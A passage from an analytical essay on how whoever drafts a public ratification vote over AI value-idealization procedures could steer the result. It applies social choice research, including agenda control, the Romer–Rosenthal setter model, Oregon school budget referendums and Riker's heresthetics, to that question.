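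More voters usually mean a smaller yolk and a tighter limit. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, collect simulations that scatter voters at random over a 10-by-10 square. The average yolk radius was 0.66 with 25 voters, 0.44 with 75, and about 0.175 with 701 to 1,001. With that last radius, a limit of four radii would be about 0.7, or 7% of the square's width. They also report that the uncovered set usually extends only 2 to 2.5 radii from the centre, so the limit is usually tighter still.

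This is because a large random sample balances better than a small one. Suppose public opinion has a centre, a point such that every line through it has half the public on each side. A few voters drawn at random will balance around that point only roughly, but with thousands of voters, every median line passes close to it. Craig Tovey proved in 1990 that the yolk's expected radius shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows, but his proof assumes that opinion has such a centre. The three blocs do not have one. A horizontal line through the centre of their yolk has a third of the public above it and two thirds below. Adding a million people to each bloc would leave the radius at 1.07.

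How much a large electorate restrains the drafter therefore depends on whether opinion is spread around a middle or gathered in separate camps. Nobody has measured which is true of opinion on idealization procedures. Camps seem quite possible, because some people mainly trust individuals, others trust groups, and others trust only human deliberation.

### Voting on one question at a time

Other limits on the drafter work even if voters don't look ahead. The drafter could reach (3.4, −4.2) because each proposal could change both features at once. Suppose instead that the public votes separately on how far a procedure may depart from present values (*x*) and how far it extrapolates people jointly (*y*), and that the middle voter's answer wins each time. The three blocs want 0, 4 and 2 on the first question, so the answer is 2. On the second they want 0, 0 and 3, so the answer is 0 and the result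 is (2, 0).

No majority would then change either answer alone. Many points still beat (2, 0), including (1.5, 0.5), which the cautious and sociable blocs both prefer, but the rules don't allow that proposal because it changes both answers at once. The outcome is stable because the rules exclude the proposals that would defeat it. Gerald Kramer studied voting of this kind in 1972, and Shepsle (1979) developed the general idea in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, calling it *structure-induced equilibrium*.

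Someone still has to choose the two questions. The drafter could ask how large the sum of *x* and *y* should be, and then how far *y* should exceed *x*. This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The new questions cover the same procedures, and any pair of answers still picks out a single point. On the sum, the blocs want 0, 4 and 5, so the answer is 4. On the difference, they want 0, −4 and 1, so the answer is 0. The result is now (2, 2).

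| Questions | Result | Cautious bloc's distance | Bold bloc's distance | Sociable bloc's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, then *y* | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Sum, then difference | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.00 |

Two thirds of the public prefer (2, 0) to (2, 2), but they would get (2, 2) if someone from the sociable bloc wrote the questions. A drafter from the cautious bloc would turn the original questions about 15 degrees the other way. The outcome would be roughly (1.39, 0.69), which is 1.55 from the cautious bloc's ideal point.

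The yolk also limits this kind of influence. Each answer fixes a median line, and every median line touches or crosses the yolk. The two lines meet at a right angle, so their intersection is at most about 1.4 yolk radii from the yolk's centre. With three separate camps, the drafter can still make a real difference by choosing the questions, but the choice would hardly matter with a large public whose views are spread around a centre.

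Voting on separate questions might also be harder than the example suggests, because each bloc in the example has a favourite answer to one question that doesn't depend on the answer to the other. Real voters might accept a procedure that departs far from their present values only if it extrapolates people together. They would then have to guess whether it will do so before they could vote on how far it may depart, and the order of the questions would matter again.

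### Riker's objection

If the rules decide the outcome, people who care about the outcome will want to change the rules. Riker (1980) raises this objection to the idea that fixed procedures bring stability in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, which describes institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". A rule holds for a while, but those who keep losing under it have a reason to attack it. If voters can foresee what each rule will lead to, they will rank the rules as they rank the outcomes, so any cycle among the outcomes will also appear among the rules.

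The running example supports his claim. Suppose the public first votes on which of A, B and C should enter last, and everyone expects strategic voting afterwards. Putting B last elects A, putting C last elects B, and putting A last elects C. So 69% prefer B last to C last, 71% prefer C last to A last, and 60% prefer A last to B last. These are the same majorities and the same cycle as before, so whoever arranges the vote on the order can now decide the result.

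Shepsle later conceded part of this point. In his earlier work he took the rules as given, but *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016) treats them as lasting only while hardly anyone gains by departing from them. He thinks they often do last, because people are unsure how a new rule would affect them. A legislature's rules, for example, will apply to bills that nobody has thought of yet. US senators changed the rule for ending debate in 1917 and again in 1975, and many attempts in between failed. Shepsle suggests that many senators who held back expected to need the stricter rule themselves one day. People may even reject a change they know will help most of them if they can't tell who will lose.

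But he also shows how easily a majority can get round a rule. In January 1890, Democrats in the US House of Representatives tried to block business by sitting in the chamber and refusing to answer to their names, so that too few members would count as present. The Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the clerk record them as present anyway. No standing rule allowed this, but a majority backed him, and the House wrote the practice into its rules about two weeks later.

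Uncertainty would protect the rules of a ratification vote less well than those of a legislature. The vote would probably take place once, on one menu, so people would not be giving up a rule they might need later. Once they had seen the menu and a few polls, they could work out which order suited them. Shepsle's argument would apply much better if the public, or whoever acts for it, settled the order and the questions before anyone knew the options.

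### Whether ordinary voters could look ahead

Voters can look ahead without exact figures. According to Feld and colleagues, they need to know which options beat which. They also have to know the order in advance and, importantly, have some idea of whether others are looking ahead too. Suppose the order is A, B, C, D, and any bloc that looks ahead correctly predicts how the others will vote.

| Who looks ahead | Result |
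|---|---|
| Nobody | D |
| Only the 31% who like B best | D |
| Only the 40% who like A best | B |
| Only the 29% who like C best | A |
| Everybody | A |

If the 40% know that nobody else is looking ahead, they can see that A would lose to C and that C would lose to D, so they settle for B in the first vote, and B goes on to win. The 31% can do nothing useful on their own, because they already vote for B against A and lose.

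The voters who like C best can do the most to stop D. When A meets C, A starts with 40% and needs a little over 10 points more, so just over a third of the 29% who like C best would have to switch to A. But they would have to vote against their favourite while polls show it beating A by 60% to 40%, and to do that they must understand that C would win this vote and lose the next one.

It would be harder still on a single ranked ballot, where officials compare the procedures pair by pair after the polls close. C's supporters would have to rank A above C before seeing any results.

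Most people would not need to work this out for themselves, because a campaign against D could tell C's supporters that C cannot beat D. Persuading them to act on it would be more awkward. Dutta and colleagues mention that some members of the US House in the 1950s may have avoided a strategic vote because it would have been hard to explain to their constituents. Voters with a secret ballot don't have to explain their choice, but the leaders of a campaign for C would, and they might not want to spend the last week telling people to vote for A.

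A drafter who cannot tell how many people will look ahead also takes a risk. The order A, B, C, D might produce D, but it might produce A or B instead. Only a drafter who wants A can choose an order that produces the result they want both when everybody looks ahead and when nobody does. Two such orders are C, D, A, B and B, C, A, D.

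## How often agendas have decided real choices

In the 1970s the economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine, both members of a large flying club, set out to steer its choice of aircraft by writing the agenda. They too had to guess how the others would vote. Plott and Levine (1978) explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that the club could have bought hundreds of thousands of different fleets. Earlier discussions had cut these to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

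No meeting can compare a few hundred fleets in pairs, so Plott and Levine arranged the choice as a series of questions. Each question divided the remaining fleets into groups, and the vote eliminated the losing group. The club chose the fleet that Plott and Levine wanted. Nobody could repeat the meeting with different questions to see whether the agenda had caused this result, so Plott and Levine then tested the method in the laboratory.

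### Grouping the options

The same method would work on the four idealization procedures. Suppose people vote at each step for the group that contains their favourite among the procedures still available. The three series of questions below all sound reasonable, and each produces a different winner.

| First question | Next question | Last question | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should people think alone or together? (Together, 60–40) | In the AI's model or in person? (In the model, 71–29) | Should living people check the result? (Yes, 100–0) | B |
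| Should an AI extrapolate people's values, or should an assembly deliberate? (AI, 71–29) | Alone or together? (Alone, 69–31) | None needed | A |
| Should the AI model how people would influence one another? (No, 69–31) | Extrapolation or an assembly? (An assembly, 60–40) | None needed | C |

However, voters may not choose between groups in this way. Plott and Levine allowed for three rules of thumb. A member might vote for the group containing their favourite, against the group containing their least favourite, or for the group they liked better on average.

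In the first series, the result depends on which rule voters use to judge a group of options. The 29% who like C best vote "together" if they go by their favourite. But "together" also includes D, their last choice, so they vote "alone" if they want to avoid the worst. They also vote "alone" if they go by the average and count each step down their ranking as an equal loss. The other two blocs vote the same way under all three rules. Under either of the last two rules, A therefore wins at once by 69% to 31%, and the drafter who was counting on B loses. To use grouped questions safely, a drafter needs to know how people judge a group of options as well as how they rank the options in it.

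Plott and Levine claimed only that controlling the agenda could control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew how wide the range was. Discussion was an obvious limit, because it lets members warn each other and coordinate, but the early experiments had restricted it rather severely. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) reported a new experiment designed to encourage discussion, which several theories predicted would weaken the agenda's influence. But the agenda remained the predominant factor in what the groups chose.

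### Dividing the work among subcommittees

A drafter can also decide who narrows the list. In experiments reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob 2017), ten people had to choose one of fifteen options. An administrator who partly knew their preferences wanted a particular option to win, but could not remove any option or bribe anyone. The administrator chose the members, chair and list of options for each of two subcommittees. Each subcommittee picked one option by majority rule, and all ten people then voted between the two. The group tended to choose the option the administrator wanted, and participants thought the process was fair.

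A drafter could use this structure to elect D even when every procedure is under consideration. One subcommittee chooses between A and D, and most of its members come from the 31% who rank A last, so it picks D. The other chooses between B and C, and most of its members come from the 29% who like C best, so it picks C. In the final vote, the whole public chooses D over C by 71% to 29%.

Plott and Merlob's participants did not know what the administrator was trying to achieve, and the two subcommittees worked separately. Plott and Merlob suggest that this lack of information may be essential. If the second subcommittee knew that the first was sending D forward, C's supporters could see that C would lose to D, and they could send B forward instead. A ratification vote would attract far more scrutiny than a laboratory committee, though the public might pay less attention to the drafting groups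 that meet before it.

The order of votes can matter even when proposals do not compete. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) gave three-person committees three yes-or-no proposals. Each proposal, if passed, gave one member six points and took two from each of the others. Purely selfish members should reject all three in any order. In practice, members often supported early proposals hoping that others would return the favour, so a chair could gain by putting their own proposal first. Chairs gained most when everyone could see how each person voted. This kind of trading could happen in a small drafting committee but hardly among millions of people voting once by secret ballot.

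### When anyone can propose an alternative

Committees behave differently when every member can make proposals. In the experiments reported in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (Fiorina and Plott, 1978), five people chose a point on a plane, and each earned more money the closer the final point was to their own ideal point. Anyone could propose a replacement for the current point, and the committee stopped when a majority voted to adjourn. One version had a *core*, a point that no other point could beat in a majority vote. In another, the experimenters removed the core by moving one member's ideal point slightly.

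Committees chose points close to the core, an outcome that no majority would vote to replace, when there was one. Without a core, majority votes can in theory lead to any outcome, by McKelvey's theorem, but the outcomes were only slightly more scattered and stayed near the middle. Groups whose members were paid little for a favorable outcome behaved considerably differently, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to public votes, where no single ballot is likely to change the result.

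In 2006, William Bianco and three co-authors compared the outcomes of nearly a dozen experiments of this kind with the uncovered set, the options that strategic voters could be expected to stay within. About 90% of the outcomes were inside it, according to *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* (Grofman and Godfrey, 2014). *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, 2008) reported new experiments with five people voting by computer and 35 voting on paper. The outcomes again lay overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, and they shifted with it when preferences changed.

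This does not prove that the members were looking ahead. Grofman and Godfrey point out that another theory accounts for 90% of the same outcomes. It predicts that committees settle on points that few other points can beat, which may happen simply because such points survive more challenges. Those points are close to the centre of the uncovered set, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using the data.

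A third possibility is that voters care about fairness. *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (Sauermann 2021) kept the uncovered set in the same place while changing how fairly the available points divided the money. The results strongly favoured the view that members care about what others receive. If so, fair-minded voters could have stopped the chain of votes on the plane at its first step by refusing a tiny gain that badly disappointed the third bloc.

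The core attracts committees less strongly than the early experiments implied. McKelvey and Ordeshook (1981), in *Experiments on the Core*, concluded that whether a core exists does not by itself determine what committees choose. In vote-trading experiments they reported elsewhere, committees chose the core less than half the time. Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, had committees decide repeatedly with Fiorina and Plott's ideal points and found that their choices drifted away from the core over time. Removing the core still made no noticeable difference to behaviour.

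None of these committees had a drafter with sole control over proposals, so their results show how stable open majority voting is but are weak evidence of how much a drafter can achieve. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller tested the drafter's position more directly in 1984 and found that people with control of the agenda did not exploit it fully. But every participant in these experiments knew exactly how much each outcome would pay them, while people voting on idealization procedures would not know exactly what they stood to gain from each outcome.

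### How often majorities cycle

Reordering pairwise votes helps a drafter only if the majorities cycle, and cycles are uncommon in large electorates. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, covered 37 studies of 265 elections and found cycles in 25 of the elections, or 9.4%. That figure is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about elections with cycles.

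A much larger collection comes from an online service that lets anyone run a poll with ranked ballots. Andrew Myers (2024), who operates it, analysed more than 10,000 polls in *The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections*. About 17% of the polls with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner because of a cycle or a tie. The share fell to about 2% with at least 100 voters and about 1% with at least 300.

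Elections would lack a Condorcet winner much more often if voters ranked the options at random. If each voter were equally likely to hold any possible ranking, a very large electorate would have no Condorcet winner about 8.8% of the time with three options and about 17.5% of the time with four. Real voters' rankings have more in common than random ones. In elections for public office, much of that similarity comes from parties and a familiar left-to-right scale.

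Voters would have no such scale for idealization procedures, so cycles may not be as rare as they are in ordinary elections. The drafter could also influence the result without a cycle. If most voters were close to guessing, the majorities would be narrow, and a small change in how the options were presented could reverse them.

A Condorcet winner can also lose when the drafter groups the options, even if majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the 29% who like C best rank B second instead of A. B is now the Condorcet winner, since it beats A by 60% to 40% and C by 71% to 29%. If the first question is still whether the AI should model how people would influence one another, and everyone votes sincerely, the supporters of A and C vote "no" to keep their favourites, which eliminates B and D. C then beats A by 60% to 40%. Voters who looked ahead would see that the first question was really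 a choice between B and C, and would keep B.

### The dispute over Riker's examples

William Riker used cases from American history to argue that cycles were common and politically important. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that every one of those cases depends on mistaken assumptions about what the people involved wanted.

One case concerns a 1956 bill to give states federal money for building schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to withhold the money from segregated schools. The House of Representatives adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Apparently, a majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a majority preferred no bill to the amended one. If a majority also preferred the original bill to no bill, these majority preferences formed a cycle.

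The House did not vote on that last comparison, so Riker had to infer the result. In his account, some Republicans who opposed school aid voted for the amendment because it would drive away Southern Democrats who would otherwise have supported the bill. Mackie objects that this treats Northern Democrats as irrational, since they wanted school aid but would have had to help pass an amendment that was going to kill it. If the original bill would have failed anyway, "no bill" was the Condorcet winner and the amendment did not change the outcome. John Gilmour also rejected the cycle in *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* (2001).

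Riker, Arthur Denzau and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1985 that Northern members could not easily have explained to their constituents a vote against a civil-rights amendment. The argument is plausible and may explain their votes, but it doesn't show that the original bill had a majority.

Legislatures may sometimes cycle even though Mackie succeeded against Riker's examples. Eric Browne and Keith Hamm reported evidence in 1996 of a cycle in the French National Assembly's early votes on the electoral reform of 1951. Cycles are also hard to prove from legislative records, because a chamber often skips one of the comparisons needed, and whoever controls the agenda may have arranged that. But missing votes cannot support Riker's claim that cycles were widespread. Thomas Stratmann looked for indirect signs of cycling in federal spending across US congressional districts from 1985 to 1990. If majorities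 kept shifting, gains and losses should have evened out over the years, but the same districts tended to keep winning or losing.

### Whether discussion removes cycles

Cycles can disappear even if people disagree about the best option, as long as enough of them have single-peaked preferences along the same line. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013) tested whether discussion moves people toward such preferences. They used Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts.

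Their measure is the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single line. In the running example this is 71%, because the rankings of the 40% and 31% groups fit the line A, B, D, C, and those of the 29% group do not. After discussion, participants' rankings generally came closer to fitting a single line, although participants did not generally agree more about which option was best. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

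A fairly modest change would end the cycle among the three blocs. Suppose discussion persuades some of C's supporters that thinking together matters more than they had realized, so they now rank the procedures C, D, B, A. If more than 19% of the public changed this way, B would beat A as well as C and D. About 90% of rankings would then fit the line.

Idealization procedures are a low-profile subject, the kind on which List and colleagues found the largest gains from discussion. However, their participants had time set aside for the subject, and most referendum voters would not. Discussion also has to start from some description of how the options differ. Briefing material that orders the procedures from "least checked" to "most checked" would encourage people to rank them differently than material that orders them from "individual" to "collective". Either scale could end the cycle, but the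 winner might depend on which one the drafter used.

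## What happens if the vote fails

In a ratification vote the public can also reject everything on the menu, so what people will accept depends on what they would get by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed this for local spending referendums. A school board or public agency proposes a budget, and residents can only vote yes or no. If they vote no, a legal rule sets the budget.

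Suppose idealization procedures differ only in how far they let an AI depart from people's present values, and each voter prefers whichever option is closer to their own favourite point. The median voter's favourite is at *m*. The fallback is at *q*, below *m*, and the drafter wants to go as far up the scale as possible. The median voter will accept any proposal closer to *m* than the fallback is. The fallback is *m* − *q* away, so the upper limit for a proposal is *m* + (*m* − *q*), or 2*m* − *q*. Everyone whose favourite is above *m* will also vote for such a proposal, which gives it a majority.

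If *m* = 4 and the fallback is 0, which means an AI that serves present values exactly, the drafter can win approval for proposals up to just under 8. If the fallback is −2, perhaps an AI tied to values that people have already given up, the limit rises to just under 10. If it is 3, the limit falls to just under 5. A majority would choose 4 over any of these proposals, but 4 is not on the ballot, and voters cannot hold out for it if nobody else may propose it.

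The formula works only if voters dislike going too far exactly as much as not going far enough. Without assuming this, Romer and Rosenthal prove that when the fallback is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it never reduces what the proposer can get. Oddly, this means residents may be better off if the school board can raise some tax without their approval, because a "no" vote then still leaves them with some school funding.

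Adding options to the ballot may not help voters. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the drafter offers a menu of 7.5 and 7.8. Voters first choose between the two and then decide whether to adopt the winner. The median voter prefers 7.5, so it wins the first vote. It then beats the fallback because it is 3.5 from the median voter's favourite, while the fallback is 4 away. The drafter has given up only half a unit of the 8 available, even though the public had a choice.

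### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing their model in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount of property tax without a vote. That amount was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Anything above it needed the voters' approval. In many districts the permitted amount was too small to run the schools, and in some it was zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to ask voters for money every year. In the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985), Verne Duncan, the state schools superintendent, described the traditional message as "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools".

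Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to stay open. Boards proposed 14.3% more where the fallback looked to voters to be just below that amount than where it looked just above it. The 14.3% figure is rough, and given its standard error, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

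Voters' mistakes about the fallback also helped the boards. Districts received state aid, averaging $229 per student, whether or not the budget passed, but voters behaved as if it did not exist. If they had known about it, they would have thought nearly every district was above the closure threshold, and the threat of closure would have been much weaker.

All 111 districts eventually passed a budget, 69 of them at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Rejection usually did not lead to a much smaller budget. Of the 42 boards that lost the first vote, 16 put the same proposal to voters again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%.

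A threat can still fail if the proposer misjudges the voters. In 1985, during a local recession, voters in the small town of Sandy rejected three requests from the school board. The board then cut $114,000 from the budget and warned that the schools would close, but it lost again, this time by 35 votes. The schools closed three days later, and the board put the same request on the next ballot.

The best test came in 1987, when Oregon changed the fallback across the state at once. Comparing districts in 1971 was a weaker test because they differed in many ways besides their fallbacks. Voters had refused a "safety net" for school budgets in 1977 by 252,061 to 112,570, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985). They approved one in 1987 by 223,417 to 178,839, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Limits on School District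 Property Taxes, Measure 2 (May 1987)*. A district that lost its budget vote could now keep levying the amount voters had last approved. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited boards' ability to use the fallback to win approval for relatively large budgets. By late September 1987, 37 districts had used the safety net after losing votes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987).

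Oregon had earlier tried to solve the problem by requiring districts, from 1979, to split their requests into an "A" part, which covered a base year's operating levy plus an allowance for growth, and a "B" part for anything more. Voters could approve A and refuse B, and in most districts A was enough to keep the schools open. Unlike the choice between 7.5 and 7.8, this let people refuse an increase without risking closure. Property tax levies still rose by 17.5% in 1980 and 20.5% in 1981, but the state was also paying homeowners tax relief on A and not on B, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of splitting the question.

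Not every proposer pushes for as much as possible. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted. Whoever drafts the options for a national or global vote would be further from the voters than any school board, and so may behave more like the large districts.

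### Who controls the fallback

State law set the fallback for Oregon's school boards, which could exploit it but not choose it. No law specifies what should happen if the public rejects every idealization procedure, so someone would have to choose a fallback. Three possible fallbacks would each give control to different people.

The first possibility is that the AI's developer deploys it with values the developer chooses itself. If the developer also decides what goes on the ballot, the vote may hardly constrain it. Suppose the developer's favourite point on the scale is 10, but it puts 9.9 on the ballot and announces that it will use 10 if the public votes no. Everyone whose favourite is below 9.95 then votes yes. The result could be close to unanimous although the median voter wanted 4, and the developer could present it as a mandate. A threatening fallback can thus produce a large majority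 for a proposal that hardly anyone likes, because people vote for it to avoid something they like even less.

The developer might instead threaten to use −2, hoping to win approval for almost 10. This threat is harder to believe, since carrying it out would leave the developer 12 units from its favourite. Voters who thought it was bluffing could safely refuse. The threat would be more credible if the developer had signed a binding contract to use −2 or had already built the system that way.

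Voters may also be unable to check what the fallback would be. In *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, Banks (1990) studied a version of Romer and Rosenthal's model in which only the proposer knows what follows a failed vote. Voters can then learn about the fallback from the proposal itself, and a careful proposer takes this into account. A developer that has tested its system in private would be in much the same position as this proposer.

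A second possible fallback is not to deploy the AI. A developer can promise this for its own system, but only governments could hold every developer to it. If governments did not, people who rejected the menu might get a rival's AI, with values that nobody had put to a vote.

Romer and Rosenthal give another example in which the fallback, like doing without the AI, is not a point on the scale. An agency asks three voters to pay for a new bridge, and if they refuse, they keep the old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more they will approve, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a sum that all three think is too high. Similarly, if every voter thought no deployment was worse than any of the four procedures, a ballot with only D on it would pass unanimously, even though everyone prefers B. If most people were content to wait, the drafter would have to offer something they wanted. A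 drafter would therefore gain by persuading the public that waiting is dangerous, whether or not it is.

The third fallback is a delay followed by a new draft. Its effect depends on what people expect the next draft to contain and how much they mind waiting for it. If the median voter expects the next proposal to be at 5, and minds the delay as much as half a unit of distance, they will accept anything up to 5.5 now. In the running example, suppose D is alone on the ballot and voters don't mind the delay. If they expect B next, they reject D unanimously. If they expect A, they reject D by 69% to 31%, and if they expect C, they adopt D by 71% to 29%.

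Expectations about what follows a failed vote would be hard to manipulate if a new drafter wrote the next draft. If the same drafter writes every draft, the chance to try again can help that drafter more than the threat of a bad fallback.

### A drafter who can propose again after every vote

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game that starts with a default option and has a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the drafter proposes an option, and voters choose by majority between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The voters and the drafter anticipate later rounds but cannot commit to what they will do in them.

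Their main theorem depends on a condition they call *manipulability*. It holds if, for every option except the drafter's favourite, there is another that both the drafter and a majority of voters prefer. Suppose there are finitely many options, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one. Then the drafter is certain to get their favourite from every starting point if and only if manipulability holds.

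The condition holds in the running example for a drafter who ranks the procedures D, C, A, B. Both this drafter and a majority prefer A to B, C to A, and D to C. The table shows the final result when everyone looks ahead.

| Procedure in force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | D | D |
| B | A | C | D |
| C | D | D | D |
| D | D | D | D |

Suppose B is in force with three rounds left, and the drafter proposes A. Adopting A will lead to D, while keeping B will lead to C. Since 71% prefer D to C, A passes. The drafter then proposes C. If voters keep A, C will beat it in the last round, but if they adopt C now, D will beat C in the last round. The 40% therefore vote to replace A, their favourite procedure, with C, their least favourite, because otherwise they would end up with C. In the last round, D beats C. Voters have looked ahead correctly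 in every round, but they have replaced B with D even though all of them prefer B to D.

Under a fixed agenda, strategic voters could not end up with D, because B covers it and the later challengers would be the same whichever of the two survived. Starting from B, the best outcome this drafter could get under a fixed agenda is C, by putting C against B and then the winner against A. A drafter who can respond to each vote can choose the next challenger based on which option survives. If B survives, the drafter proposes A, but if D survives, the drafter stops making serious proposals. Voters can foresee this, but voting for B now does not protect it from the next proposal.

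The same three proposals would work if everyone voted sincerely, since a majority prefers each one to the procedure in force. This removes part of the drafter's risk under a fixed agenda, but the plan could still fail if only some voters looked ahead. For example, if only C's supporters did, they could vote to keep A in the second round and then get C in the third.

In a ratification vote, approval would normally end the process, and Ali and colleagues show that similar results hold under such rules. Suppose B takes effect only if the public rejects three drafts in a row. At the third vote, the drafter would have to offer A, the only procedure that beats B. At the second vote, voters would accept C because they would expect A if they rejected it. At the first vote, they would accept D by 71% to 29% because they would expect C next, so the drafter would never need to write the other two drafts.

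A drafter with slightly different preferences would do worse. Suppose the drafter ranks the procedures D, A, C, B, from best to worst, and A is in force. Only C beats A, and the drafter prefers A to C, so A stays however many rounds there are. The drafter would get D under a fixed agenda in which voters choose between D and A, then between the winner and C, because they would choose D in the first vote to avoid C. Without a fixed agenda, voters don't have that reason to choose D, because they know the drafter won't propose C if A survives the first vote.

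Manipulability almost always holds when options vary along three or more dimensions, as they would if the procedures differed in all four respects listed earlier. It also holds if the drafter can attach payments to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. But on the single scale, extra rounds don't help the drafter, because no majority would vote to move from 8 to anything higher.

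The theorem also requires a last round. Ali and colleagues point to earlier work in which the possibility of endless reconsideration severely limits the drafter. They conclude that a drafter would prefer a moderate number of rounds to a single vote or an open-ended process, and would benefit from inventing an excuse for a deadline. For example, a developer could say that a rival was about to launch, and voters might be unable to check.

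Oregon's school boards could hold several votes before a deadline, but Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that the boards planned a series of smaller and smaller requests or learned from defeats. Only 42 boards in the sample needed a second vote, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

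## Which questions are asked and how they are worded

A drafter can influence how voters rank procedures, because those rankings depend partly on which features of a procedure people have in mind and on the words that describe it, and the drafter can influence both. Arranging the votes or choosing the fallback, by contrast, need not change the rankings.

Riker used the word *heresthetics* for winning by changing the options people face, or the question they think they are answering, rather than by persuading them to believe or want something different. *Comment: Riker's Rhetoric of Ratification* quotes his definition: "the manipulation of the structure of tastes and alternatives within which decisions are made". The main devices he described were controlling the agenda, voting strategically and adding a new dimension to a dispute.

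### Lincoln's question at Freeport

One of Riker's best-known cases comes from 1858, when the Republican Abraham Lincoln was trying to take Stephen Douglas's seat in the US Senate. Douglas, a Democrat, wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide whether to allow slavery. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1857 that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories, which suggested that settlers could not ban it either. In a debate at Freeport, Illinois, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood.

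If Douglas said no, he would lose votes in Illinois, where many people opposed the spread of slavery. If he said yes, he would lose Southern support for a later presidential run. He said yes and kept his seat. In 1860 the Democrats split. Northerners nominated Douglas, Southerners nominated John Breckinridge, and Lincoln became president with just under 40% of the popular vote.

All three devices appear in this story. Lincoln controlled the agenda by choosing the question, and the question brought a divisive issue into a party that had held together on others. In 1860, Lincoln's opponents in a few Northern states voted strategically by combining behind joint tickets, even though they preferred different candidates. This helped Douglas win three of New Jersey's seven electoral votes.

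The question itself may have had little effect. Douglas had given much the same answer in earlier speeches, and he had already angered Southern Democrats by opposing a proslavery constitution for Kansas. Even if all the votes against Lincoln in 1860 had gone to one opponent, Lincoln would have won 169 electoral votes, more than the 152 he needed. Mackie rejects Riker's account of this period too.

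Riker and Evelyn Fink studied a case closer to a ratification vote, the adoption of the US Constitution. Its supporters wanted each state to ratify it without conditions, but many delegates wanted changes first. The supporters kept ratification formally unconditional and informally promised later amendments. In February 1788 the Massachusetts convention ratified the Constitution by 187 votes to 168 and recommended a list of amendments. A drafter could also promise later changes to an idealization procedure, but somebody would need the power to make them. Congress could still amend the Constitution with the states' consent, but under procedure D nobody might be able to amend anything.

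### Splitting the majority for B

A question like Lincoln's could split the 71% majority that prefers B to C in the running example. Suppose C's supporters ask whether B gives weight to animals directly, or only as far as humans would come to care about them. Either answer from B's supporters moves 25% of the public from B to C, though a different 25% in each case, and reduces B's support to 46%.

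C's supporters can avoid the question by saying that the assembly will decide. D treats animals as B does, so it would also lose to C, and C already beats A. C is now the Condorcet winner, although nobody has changed their mind about whether people should think alone or together.

To split B's majority, the question has to be one on which those voters disagree. They would not split over whether living people should keep a veto, because every voter prefers B to D, but they might split over whether national governments or a random sample of citizens should hold it.

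C's supporters may have tactical reasons for asking about animals, but voters still have good reason to want an answer. Ryan, in an essay that discusses Riker's work, warns that habitually treating political arguments as disguised tactics threatens the deliberation that democratic policy-making depends on. Voters also sometimes decide on something other than the question asked. Ropponen (2019) points out in *Referendums and agendas* that people may use a referendum to protest against politicians not named on the ballot. In a ratification vote, many people might be voting on whether they trust the company building the AI.

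### The wording of the EU referendum

Before the United Kingdom voted on its membership of the European Union in 2016, officials and pollsters tested several versions of the question. Some participants in 2013 research on an earlier version did not know that the country was a member, according to The Irish Times' *Some British voters do not know they are in EU*. The Electoral Commission, which assesses referendum questions, recommended the word "remain" partly to make clear that the country was already a member.

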